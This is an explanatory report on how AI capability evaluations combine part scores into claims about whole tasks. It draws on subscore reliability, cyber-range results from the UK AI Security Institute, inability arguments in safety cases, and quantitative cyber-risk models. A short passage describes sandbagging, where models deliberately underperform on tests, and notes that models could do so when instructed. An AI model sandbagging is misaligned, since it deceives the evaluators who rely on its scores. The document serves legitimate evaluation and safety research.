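Even if two parts measure different abilities, the score on one of them may be too noisy to be worth reporting. In 2008, the statistician Shelby Haberman published a test for this problem in subscores, which are scores on one part of a longer exam. An observed score is a true score plus chance error. The true score is the average score over endless equivalent sets of questions. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores.

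Evaluators can estimate an agent's true repair score from its observed repair score or from its observed total for the whole evaluation. The accuracy of the first estimate equals the reliability of the observed repair score, and the accuracy of the second equals the squared correlation between the true repair score and the observed total. Under Haberman's test, the repair score adds information only if the first estimate is more accurate.

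The evaluators calculate the squared correlation by squaring the correlation between the true repair score and the true total, then multiplying the result by the total's reliability. In this example, the reliability is 0.70 for the repair score and 0.95 for the total.

| Correlation between true repair score and true total | Squared correlation with the observed total | Reliability of the repair score | Does the repair score add information? |
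|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95² × 0.95 = 0.86 | 0.70 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.80² × 0.95 = 0.61 | 0.70 | Yes |

The total can measure repair better than the repair score does because it is based on many more questions. When the true scores are so closely related, the extra questions reduce chance error by more than their different content distorts the estimate. With these reliabilities, the two effects balance at a correlation of about 0.86.

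The evaluators can also make the repair score more reliable by adding tasks. Under the standard formula for lengthening a test, tripling the number of tasks would raise its reliability from 0.70 to about 0.88. If the total stayed the same, the repair score would narrowly pass even at a correlation of 0.95. A part that fails Haberman's test may therefore measure a distinct ability but have too few tasks to pass.

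A subscore can also pass because the total score is unreliable. Federiakin estimated the reliability of the overall ability score on the second leaderboard at 0.58 with raw scores and 0.79 after the correction for guessing. With a total reliability of 0.58, a true correlation of 0.95 gives only 0.52, so the repair score passes easily. A test is more reliable across models that range from very weak to very strong than across a few leading models with similar scores, so evaluators should estimate reliability on the kind of models they intend to compare.

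### Why correlation does not make parts interchangeable

Haberman's test measures average accuracy across a group, but the software company wants to know about one agent. Suppose that scores for finding and repairing faults have a correlation of 0.95 across 40 agents. A developer then trains one of the agents on thousands of faults whose locations are given. Its success rate rises from 60% to 85% at repairing faults but stays at 60% at finding them. The other 39 agents' results are unchanged, so the correlation remains high, but anyone who used this agent's repair score to estimate how well it finds faults would greatly overestimate its ability.

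It is unsettled whether training usually works this way. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

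Epoch takes its second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch thinks the large sums developers spend on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, though such training could also improve performance on other tasks. It suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models have not been trained for and checking whether its scores follow the general component. The picture puzzles are one candidate, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they cannot be sure that a task is new to it.

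Factor analyses also treat each model as a separate observation, but many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are versions of the same base models with slightly different further training. Models in a family share training data, so one developer's decision to train on both mathematics and programming can affect dozens of rows and be mistaken for a general link between the two abilities. The effective number of observations is smaller than the number of rows, so the usual statistical tests overstate the results' precision. In an earlier factor analysis that Kearns reviews, Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates and other redundant models. Analysts could also leave out one family at a time to check whether the same factors still appear.

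Another problem, Kearns notes, is that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, so the published models are not a fair sample of the models developers could build.

Correlation also doesn't measure absolute levels. If four agents find 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the faults and repair 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of them, the two scores correlate perfectly, but even the best agent cannot repair three-quarters of the faults. Evaluators who want to rank agents could reasonably drop one test, but they need both to judge whether a particular agent can maintain software.

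### Where a capability label gets its meaning

Factors and the parts of an evaluation both need names, but researchers disagree about what a name such as "reasoning" means. It could refer only to success on a certain set of tasks, or it could get its meaning from a wider theory of how abilities relate to one another.

Federiakin finds that most benchmarks implicitly take the first view. Their creators collect a great many questions, as if these covered every aspect of the ability or were a fair sample of it. The advantage is that anyone can check a claim by running the tasks, without a theory of how a language model works. The objection is that reasoning appears in endlessly many situations, so no set of questions, however large, can be proved to represent it. Two benchmarks presented as tests of reasoning can also have little in common.

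Freiesleben (2026) defends the second view in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. A nomological network, an idea Cronbach and Meehl introduced in 1955, is a set of stated relationships among abilities and test results. In this network, "reasoning" means whatever has the expected links to particular tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and to other abilities, such as memory. Freiesleben wants researchers to state these relationships before they write a benchmark, so that the test does not leave out relevant parts of the ability (Messick's construct underrepresentation). He also warns that people who hear that a model can reason will expect of it what they expect of a person who reasons well, and that nobody has checked those expectations if the label rests on only a few tasks.

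Freiesleben also considers two rival accounts. The psychologist Denny Borsboom, like Truong and Koyejo, requires that the ability exist and cause the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because studies of their internal workings have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition, rather than for reasoning as a whole. He thinks the other account, from Messick and Kane, offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means, though he accepts that the accounts can complement one another.

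Borsboom objects that networks in psychology are rarely detailed enough to identify one ability unambiguously. Freiesleben replies that this may be a practical problem. Psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, while researchers can easily run a language model on hundreds. But more correlations will not show which relationships are part of what "reasoning" means and which are just facts about current models.

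Researchers also disagree about where the theory should come from. Freiesleben proposes starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad abilities such as reasoning, and groups those abilities under a general factor. He accepts that a network for language models may eventually look different. Kearns objects to transferring human theories because language models, unlike people, improve predictably with their number of parameters and can memorize test questions from training data. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort leaderboard tasks into abilities from the human theory and could not get an acceptable fit. Their result counts against adopting the human structure unchanged, but a revised theory might fit better.

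The software company can avoid much of this dispute by keeping its labels narrow. It can say that an agent uses users' complaints to find the faulty lines in the company's programs without having a theory of debugging. If it says that the agent understands the software, engineers will also expect the agent to explain what a function does and predict what a change will break, so the evaluators would have to test those abilities too.

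## What passing or failing one part shows about the whole

If the software company's tests show that the agent can't find faults, then it can't turn a user's complaint into a repair without help, however well it writes code. An agent that passes the fault-finding test may still be unable to maintain the software.

Failure is more informative than success here because the agent can't complete the whole task without finding the fault. Apart from variation between runs, an agent that finds 90 of the 100 faults from the complaint alone can repair at most those 90 end to end. But its score of 80 on the repair test, where the evaluators supplied the locations, doesn't limit it to 80 end to end, because searching the program itself may help it repair faults that defeated it when it knew only the line number. A part's score limits the score on the whole task only if the agent has the same inputs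 and opportunities in both tests.

Passing every listed part does not guarantee that an agent can do the whole task, because the list may be incomplete or the parts may interfere with one another. To infer that it can, evaluators also need evidence that the parts are enough when the agent does them together, and an end-to-end test provides that evidence directly.

A failure is also less reliable evidence than a success. One sound repair proves that the agent can do the job at least once in that harness, while a failure may come from a broken grader, a short time limit or bad luck. If an agent fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since an agent with that rate fails ten times in a row about 5% of the time. That rate would be poor for a software company, but an attacker who could try ten times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

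### Isolated challenges and simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability with isolated challenges and cyber ranges. In an isolated challenge, a model has to exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports how Anthropic's model did on both separate challenges and a full attack. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability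 advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the model had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

The difference between 73% and 30% does not measure the effect of a longer task. The 73% is an average over many separate challenges, while the 30% comes from repeated attempts at one network, the range. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) for each expert challenge and 100 million for the range. The range also required the model to carry information from one machine to another, and it started with the attacker already having access to the network. For these reasons, the challenge score should not be read as a success rate for the steps of the range.

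In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once but averaged 59% on end-to-end scenarios. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the first figure counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeded even once, while the second is an average.

By itself, the increase from three completions to six is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's results on AISI's other range make a real improvement more likely.

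### When an early failure hides a later skill

The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office-network sections. The newer checkpoint completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts.

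The April failure showed that the model could not complete this range in this setup, but it gave evaluators no basis for scoring the model's industrial skills, because the model never reached the parts that test them. Evaluators cannot infer those skills from the May result either, since the earlier checkpoint's skills may have differed.

Masking also distorts averages. Suppose two of ten runs reach the industrial section and one of them completes it. A 10% success rate for that section would count the eight runs that never attempted it as failures. A 50% rate would be fairer, but it rests on only two runs, which may have gone unusually well from the start. It would be better to start some runs at the industrial section.

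*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests two stages of an attack separately. One set of tasks covers breaking into web applications, and the other covers expanding access inside a network, with the agent given an entry point. The best of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, succeeded on 16.1% of the first set and 31.7% of the second. If the stages had been tested as a single chain, most runs would have ended before reaching the second stage, where the system did better.

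### The premises of an inability argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument as the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) base such an argument on tests of two skills, finding weaknesses in software and exploiting them. They treat both skills as necessary, so a low enough score on either is meant to rule out the risk.

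An argument from failure on one part to inability on the whole needs five premises:

- No other route to the whole avoids the part.
- The test is no harder than the real requirement.
- The model had enough tools, attempts and computation, and did not underperform deliberately.
- No person or tool supplies the missing part.
- The result still holds for later versions.

### Routes around the part

An agent that can't write a repair may still fix a program by restoring last week's working version. Evaluators who assumed that the agent had to write a repair would have overlooked this option.

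AISI's specialists overlooked a shortcut in Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the network of a research company with strong security controls. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. It had not planted a path through the network, but it intended models to compromise outward-facing machines before they could reach the protected internal services. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), an error in the router's configuration let the models skip that stage. A model that had failed a separate test of that stage might still have taken over the network.

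Earlier intruders can also leave a route open for later ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) observed one model building on progress a different model had already made against the same target.

Evaluators can respond by defining the part by its result instead of a method. An attack is more likely to require access to the internal systems than to require any particular way of gaining it. But no test covers every possible way, so a broader definition makes it safer to assume that the part is necessary but harder to show that the model can't do it. Goemans and colleagues handle this by testing for known kinds of attack and relying on monitoring after release for new ones. They concede that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that a developer cannot effectively withdraw an open model once others have copied it.

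Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will strengthen the network's isolation in Zero Energy and test models from one starting position outside the network and one inside it. The stronger isolation should close the known shortcut, and the inside start should show what a model can do there even if it can't get in from outside.

### How hard the test is

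To show that a model can't do a real task, evaluators need a test at least as easy as that task. To show that it can, they need one at least as hard, so the same test seldom serves both purposes. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, so a failure on it is more informative and a success less so. Zero Energy had stronger security, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports an official's view that it may be more secure than many live company networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, but this does not show that it would fail against an ordinary company.

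Tests are also rarely easier or harder than the real task in every respect. Zero Energy had no security staff, which helped the attacker. It also had none of the old, neglected systems found in many real networks, which probably made the attack harder. Evaluators cannot tell from the design alone which difference matters more.

Evaluators can get some evidence of whether a test is too hard by giving it to people of known ability. If engineers who repair the company's software every week fail the repair test, a model's failure on it doesn't show that the model can't do repairs. Goemans and colleagues propose setting pass marks this way, using people with different levels of security skill, but warn that volunteers may not share the motivation of real attackers or face the same practical constraints. Such comparisons also take time. AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of its isolated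 tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest.

### Tools, attempts and computation

A model may fail because it ran out of computation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The gains below are averages across the models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
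|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Resubmitting answers also raised models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right and by 9.3 points when they did not. Many real tasks provide that feedback. For example, a repaired program either runs or crashes.

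The objection is that evaluators can always imagine a larger budget. They can answer it in part by increasing the budget until the score stops rising. But on a suite of 71 isolated cyber challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, and on The Last Ones three of five were still improving at 100 million. Even a score that has stopped rising may reflect a limit on the number of steps or poor management of the model's context. More modestly, evaluators can include the budget in the claim. "The model failed with 100 million tokens" is limited but defensible, though it offers little reassurance about an attacker who can use more.

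A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. By December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. One check is to train the model further on examples of successful work, which should bring out an ability it is hiding. This can fail if the examples are poor or do not suit the way the model would solve the task.

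### When someone else supplies the missing part

A model that fails alone may succeed with modest help. AISI found in 2025 that models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a plasmid (a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering) but struggled to design one end to end. For example, they joined the sequences in the wrong order, which a biologist could correct. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, more concrete hints raised the best system's success rate from 16.1% to 33.0% on web applications and from 31.7% to 46.3% inside networks.

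If a person can help a model, the model's failure when it works alone is weak evidence of what the two can do together, and the best response is to test them together. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from the research organization RAND, in which 157 people were assigned to attempt security challenges with or without AI. On the easiest of three complete attack chains, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for participants with technical skills. Most estimates of the benefit were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone in both groups failed the harder chains.

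The trial's result is better evidence of inability than a model's failure alone, because the participants could supply what the model lacked. But it covers only people below expert level and the chatbots of 2025. Half of the participants with AI access had requests refused, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards.

### Later versions

The trial ended in January 2026. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available by April. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and a person stepping in only when a process hung. The later test used newer models and also let the agent act for itself, so it does not show which change mattered. Either way, the earlier finding no longer described what a novice could do with AI.

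A failure on a test can stop being representative of newer models within months, as happened with Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, solved it in all 12 attempts, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished.

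Evaluators can set an expiry date on a finding that a model can't do a task, repeat the tests for each new version, and act before a model reaches the level of capability that worries them. The two Mythos Preview results suggest repeating the tests for new checkpoints as well as new releases. A safety margin is harder to set if success on the whole task can go from never to always in one generation. Counting completed steps may give earlier warning. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones but averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview later averaged 22 and finished three times.

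### How doubt accumulates

Each premise may look safe while the argument as a whole does not. Suppose the evaluators are 95% confident in each of the five. Each then has a 5% chance of being false. If they know nothing about how the premises depend on one another, they must allow for the possibility that no two are ever false together, in which case the chances of error add up:

confidence in all five ≥ 1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

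If five premises each have a 95% chance of holding and are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they always fail together, it is 95%. Some of them probably tend to fail together. For instance, a larger budget can also help a model find another route. But evaluators would need evidence that the premises are linked in this way before claiming more than 75%, which is the lowest the chance could be under any relationship between them.

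These figures are the probability that all the argument's premises hold. The model may be incapable even if one of them is false, so the conclusion is at least 75% likely, assuming the failure on the part is real. To guarantee that the conclusion is at least 95% likely, the evaluators would need 99% confidence in every premise.

The Zero Energy forecast makes 95% look too high for the premise about later versions. If that premise were given 50%, the guaranteed minimum probability that all five premises are true would fall to 30%. If the evaluators limited the claim to the version they tested, they would not need that premise, and the guaranteed minimum for the remaining four would rise to 80%.

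A second failed part can also strengthen the evidence that the model can't do the whole task, because if the task requires both parts, being unable to do either one is enough to fail it. The second failure adds less evidence when the two tests share a weakness. For example, if the evaluators gave the model too few tokens in both tests, both failures may reflect the token limit rather than the model's ability.

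### Inability arguments in safety cases

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, breaks that risk into specific threats, and connects each threat to test results. One of its claims is that the model cannot bring a technical person without security expertise up to the level of an apprentice in the field. Goemans and colleagues reasoned that a model unable to help with the least demanding attacks was unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

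They also recorded objections beside the claims. One was that interactions may prevent combined test scores from reflecting the full range of a model's real-world ability. The template treats every claim as true or false, and they suggested that later versions assign each claim a probability and carry the uncertainty through to the conclusion.

Since then, models have passed many of the tests that an argument for their lack of dangerous cyber skills would rely on. The best models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. A few months later, Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert challenges. OpenAI now places both Astra models at the critical level for cybersecurity in its risk framework, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A general claim that these models lack dangerous cyber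 skills is no longer credible.

Goemans and colleagues listed two alternatives. A developer can argue that existing safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model will behave well even though it is capable of harm. Both require evidence other than a low capability score. Zero Energy provides no evidence about safeguards, because AISI switched them off. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* stresses that safety-critical industries keep a safety case in use from the start of development until the system is retired, so a developer using either argument has to keep revising it as the system changes.

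Narrower claims about what a model can't do may still be possible, but they need a test of the relevant part. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy results do not provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The range had no such team, so the results also provide no evidence that a model couldn't evade one.

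## Calculating success on the whole from success on the parts

In separate tests, the software company's agent finds 90% of the faults, repairs 80% of them when it knows the locations, and correctly judges 90% of finished repairs. To calculate a success rate for the whole job, the evaluators need to combine these scores in a way that matches how the job uses the parts.

### Choosing a combination rule

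The table applies five rules to two parts with success rates of 60% and 30%.

| Rule | When it fits | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | Each case needs only one of the parts | (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.3) | 45% |
| Minimum | The weakest part sets the limit | The smaller of 0.6 and 0.3 | 30% |
| AND | Each case needs both parts, and they are independent | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% |
| OR | Either part is enough, the agent can try both, and they are independent | 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) | 72% |
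| CHOICE | Either part is enough, but the agent can try only one | 0.6 or 0.3, depending on the choice | 30% to 60% |

The names AND, OR and CHOICE come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025).

A weighted mean suits an agent that handles two kinds of complaint, such as display faults and database faults. If each kind makes up half of the complaints, the equally weighted mean of the two success rates is the share of complaints that the agent will resolve. The weights should therefore match the mix of complaints the company receives, not the number of questions in each test. The mean can be badly wrong when the parts are steps that must all succeed. An agent that finds every fault but can't repair any would average 50% across the two steps and resolve no complaints.

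The minimum is useful for checking whether every part reaches a required level. When every step of a task is necessary, the minimum is the highest success rate possible for the whole task. It is the actual rate only if the agent succeeds at all the other steps whenever it succeeds at the weakest one.

OR and CHOICE apply when there are alternative routes. Suppose the agent can fix a fault by rewriting the code, which works 60% of the time, or by restoring an older version, which works 30% of the time. If it can run the program after the first attempt and then try the other route, it fails only when both routes fail, so OR fits. If it must submit one fix without testing it, CHOICE fits, and the result depends on how well the agent chooses. An agent that always rewrites succeeds 60% of the time, and one that picks at random succeeds 45% of the time. An agent that could tell in advance which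 route would work for each fault would exceed the range in the table and reach the 72% given by the OR rule. The evaluators may therefore need to test choosing as a separate ability.

### The chain rule

The product in the AND rule is a special case of the chain rule, which holds for any set of necessary steps. For the software agent, with a vertical bar meaning "given", the rule is

P(find, repair and confirm) = P(find) × P(repair | find) × P(confirm | find and repair)

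The agent finds 90 of the 100 faults and, working from its own diagnoses, repairs 54 of those 90. Suppose it then correctly accepts 50 of the 54 sound repairs. The calculation is

90/100 × 54/90 × 50/54 = 50/100

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the rule gives the right answer no matter how the steps depend on one another or interact. Multiplying the three separate scores gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, which is 15 points too high.

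To use the chain rule exactly, evaluators have to measure each step on the cases that passed the earlier steps, with the agent's own intermediate results as input. This requires running the end-to-end test, after which they could simply count the successes. The rule is still useful because it shows at which steps the cases failed. It also shows that evaluators who replace a conditional score with a separate one are ignoring both dependence and interaction.

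### Ten steps at 90%

Small uncertainties about how much the steps depend on each other matter more when a task has more steps. Suppose a task has ten necessary steps, and the agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

If the evaluators know nothing about dependence, they have to allow for the same extremes as with the premises of an inability argument. Success on the whole could be as low as 0%, if no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, or as high as 90%, if all ten always fail together. In general,

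1 − (sum of the steps' failure rates) ≤ success on the whole ≤ success rate of the weakest step

with a lower limit of zero. For three steps at 90%, the range is 70% to 90%, which may be narrow enough to act on. This is a reason to prefer a few broad steps to many narrow ones when the aim is prediction. Interaction can still push the true result outside the range if the step rates come from separate tests.

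Differences in difficulty are a common source of dependence. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 100% success rate at every step, and half are hard, with an 80% rate. The average success rate per step is 90%. If each task has ten steps, the agent completes all of the easy tasks and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the hard ones, which makes 55% overall. Fewer tasks fail than if the same step failures were spread evenly, because the failures are concentrated in the hard tasks. Evaluators who can tell the two groups apart can multiply the step success rates within each group and then take a weighted mean of the results.

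Retries change the result even more. If the agent can retry each failed step once, and the retry is independent of the first attempt, the step fails only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. The success rate for the ten steps rises from 35% to 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. One retry of the entire task would raise it only to 58%, because all ten steps would have to succeed in the same attempt.

The agent has to notice a failure before it can retry, so if it notices only half of its failures, the 90% drops to 57%. The second attempt must also have a chance of succeeding. A retry will probably fix a mistyped command, but it probably won't help an agent that doesn't know the programming language. A separate test with one attempt per step doesn't measure the agent's ability to notice errors or recover from them, though together these abilities can matter more than the score on that test.

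### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

The research organization SaferAI has used these rules to estimate how much AI increases the damage from cyberattacks. Its report, by Murray and colleagues, contains nine models. Each covers one combination of attacker, target and method, ranging from amateurs who send deceptive emails to states that steal secrets. The models estimate expected yearly damage from four factors, which in the simplest form multiply together:

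yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

If each of the four factors rose by 20%, the damage would roughly double, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. A benchmark of hacking skill is most directly relevant to the chance of success, but AI could also attract more attackers or let each attacker make more attempts.

To estimate the chance of success, the team divides an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. The team includes a tactic only if failing at it would clearly ruin the attack, so an attacker must succeed at every included tactic. Some tactics contain several techniques, which the team combines by AND, OR or CHOICE. Defining the steps carefully prevents double counting. For example, the team sometimes sets the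 success rate for preparation to 100%, because attackers who fail to prepare never launch an attack, which already lowers the number of attempts.

The team first estimates each factor for attackers who get no significant help from AI, using historical data and expert review. It then estimates how the factors change with an AI system's results on two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench contains 40 real software weaknesses from programs that pay people to report them.

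*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study that converts benchmark results into probabilities. It examines the step in an attack on a large company where the attackers create and deploy malicious software after a deceptive email has worked. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group without AI succeeds at this step 25% of the time. They then showed the experts five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5 hours 30 minutes. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI system could solve.

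The estimates rose to between 30% and 35% for the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question behind these figures. They had 15 minutes for each task, and they disagreed widely. The researchers also discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

For the nine full models, nine experts made estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. To cover more scenarios, the team asked language models to act as experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. The simulated experts came close to the human ones on probabilities, but they usually gave lower estimates for quantities, such as the number of attackers, and expressed less uncertainty.

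The team combines the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final figure is.

This spread depends greatly on how the errors are correlated. Suppose each of the ten steps is equally likely to have a success rate of 85% or 95%. If the errors are independent, high and low values tend to cancel, and 98% of the samples fall between 25% and 48%. If one expert is too optimistic or too pessimistic about every step, the result is either 20% or 60%. Murray and colleagues sample each expert's estimates separately before pooling the results, which should preserve some of this correlation.

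In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled expected damage was higher with the AI systems of 2025 than without AI. The estimates were higher still for a system that could solve every benchmark task. All four factors contributed, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. Among the attack tactics, the estimated benefit was greatest for running malicious code, causing the final damage and gaining initial access, though it varied widely within each tactic.

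Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can identify which estimates they dispute. Someone who thinks that a 30% estimate should be 10% can change it and recalculate, which isn't possible with a general judgement that the risk is high or low.

### Assumptions behind the risk models

The scenarios are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing which quantities affect which others. The simplest network for an attack is a chain in which each step depends only on the one before. The chain is exact if nobody can succeed at a step without having succeeded at all the earlier ones, because success at the previous step then implies success at all the steps before it.

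Otherwise a chain needs a further assumption. Suppose the software agent repairs six more programs without finding the fault, by restoring old versions, and correctly confirms only one of those repairs. It has now confirmed 51 of 60 sound repairs, or 85%. If the evaluators condition confirmation only on repair, they calculate the agent's success on all three steps as 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.85, or 46%, but the true figure is still 50%. To ignore whether the agent found the fault, they would have to assume that, once a program is repaired, having found the fault doesn't affect whether the agent confirms the repair.

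In the pilot, the experts estimated the probability that each step would succeed given that all the earlier steps had, as the chain rule requires. The full models are harder to fit to that rule because tactics can occur in different orders, and an attacker may use the same one several times. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a single probability covering every use of a tactic in an attack. They acknowledge that this trades accuracy for simplicity, since an attacker who has found one way to move through a network can often use it again.

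The usual OR formula assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. If an attacker can get in by deceiving an employee (40%) or by exploiting a weakness in a website (30%), the formula gives a 58% chance that at least one works. But the routes may not be independent, because a company that trains its staff probably also updates its website. If the attacker can exploit the website only at companies whose employees are also easy to deceive, the chance is still 40%. If the two weaknesses never occur at the same company, the chance is 70%. Dependence that makes AND more likely to succeed therefore makes OR less likely to succeed, so assuming independence is not always cautious.

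Finally, the team uses two benchmarks to represent many steps that the benchmarks do not resemble. Several of the scenarios include social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access, which neither benchmark measures. The team assumes that the benchmark results give some indication of ability at such steps and calls the lack of better tests a limitation. Using the same benchmarks throughout also makes the errors in different steps correlated. If Cybench exaggerates how useful a model is to real attackers, the estimates for many steps can be too high at once, and more Monte Carlo samples will not reveal the problem.

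### A constant failure rate for long tasks

The product rule can give predictions even when nobody has listed a task's steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) does this by assuming that longer tasks simply contain more steps at which an agent can fail.

His data come from the research organization METR, which measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the task's difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

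In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks, because a two-hour task is like two one-hour tasks in a row. The steps need not be equal. An hour of work gives the same answer as one step or as six steps of ten minutes each. With T50 for the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

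success = 0.5^(*t* / T50)

Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

T80 = T50 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 × T50

Under this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should therefore be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. This prediction can be checked against METR's estimates.

| Model | METR test suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
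| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Original | 2 h 53 min | 32 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

Ord considered the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to his prediction, given the noise in the data. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25.

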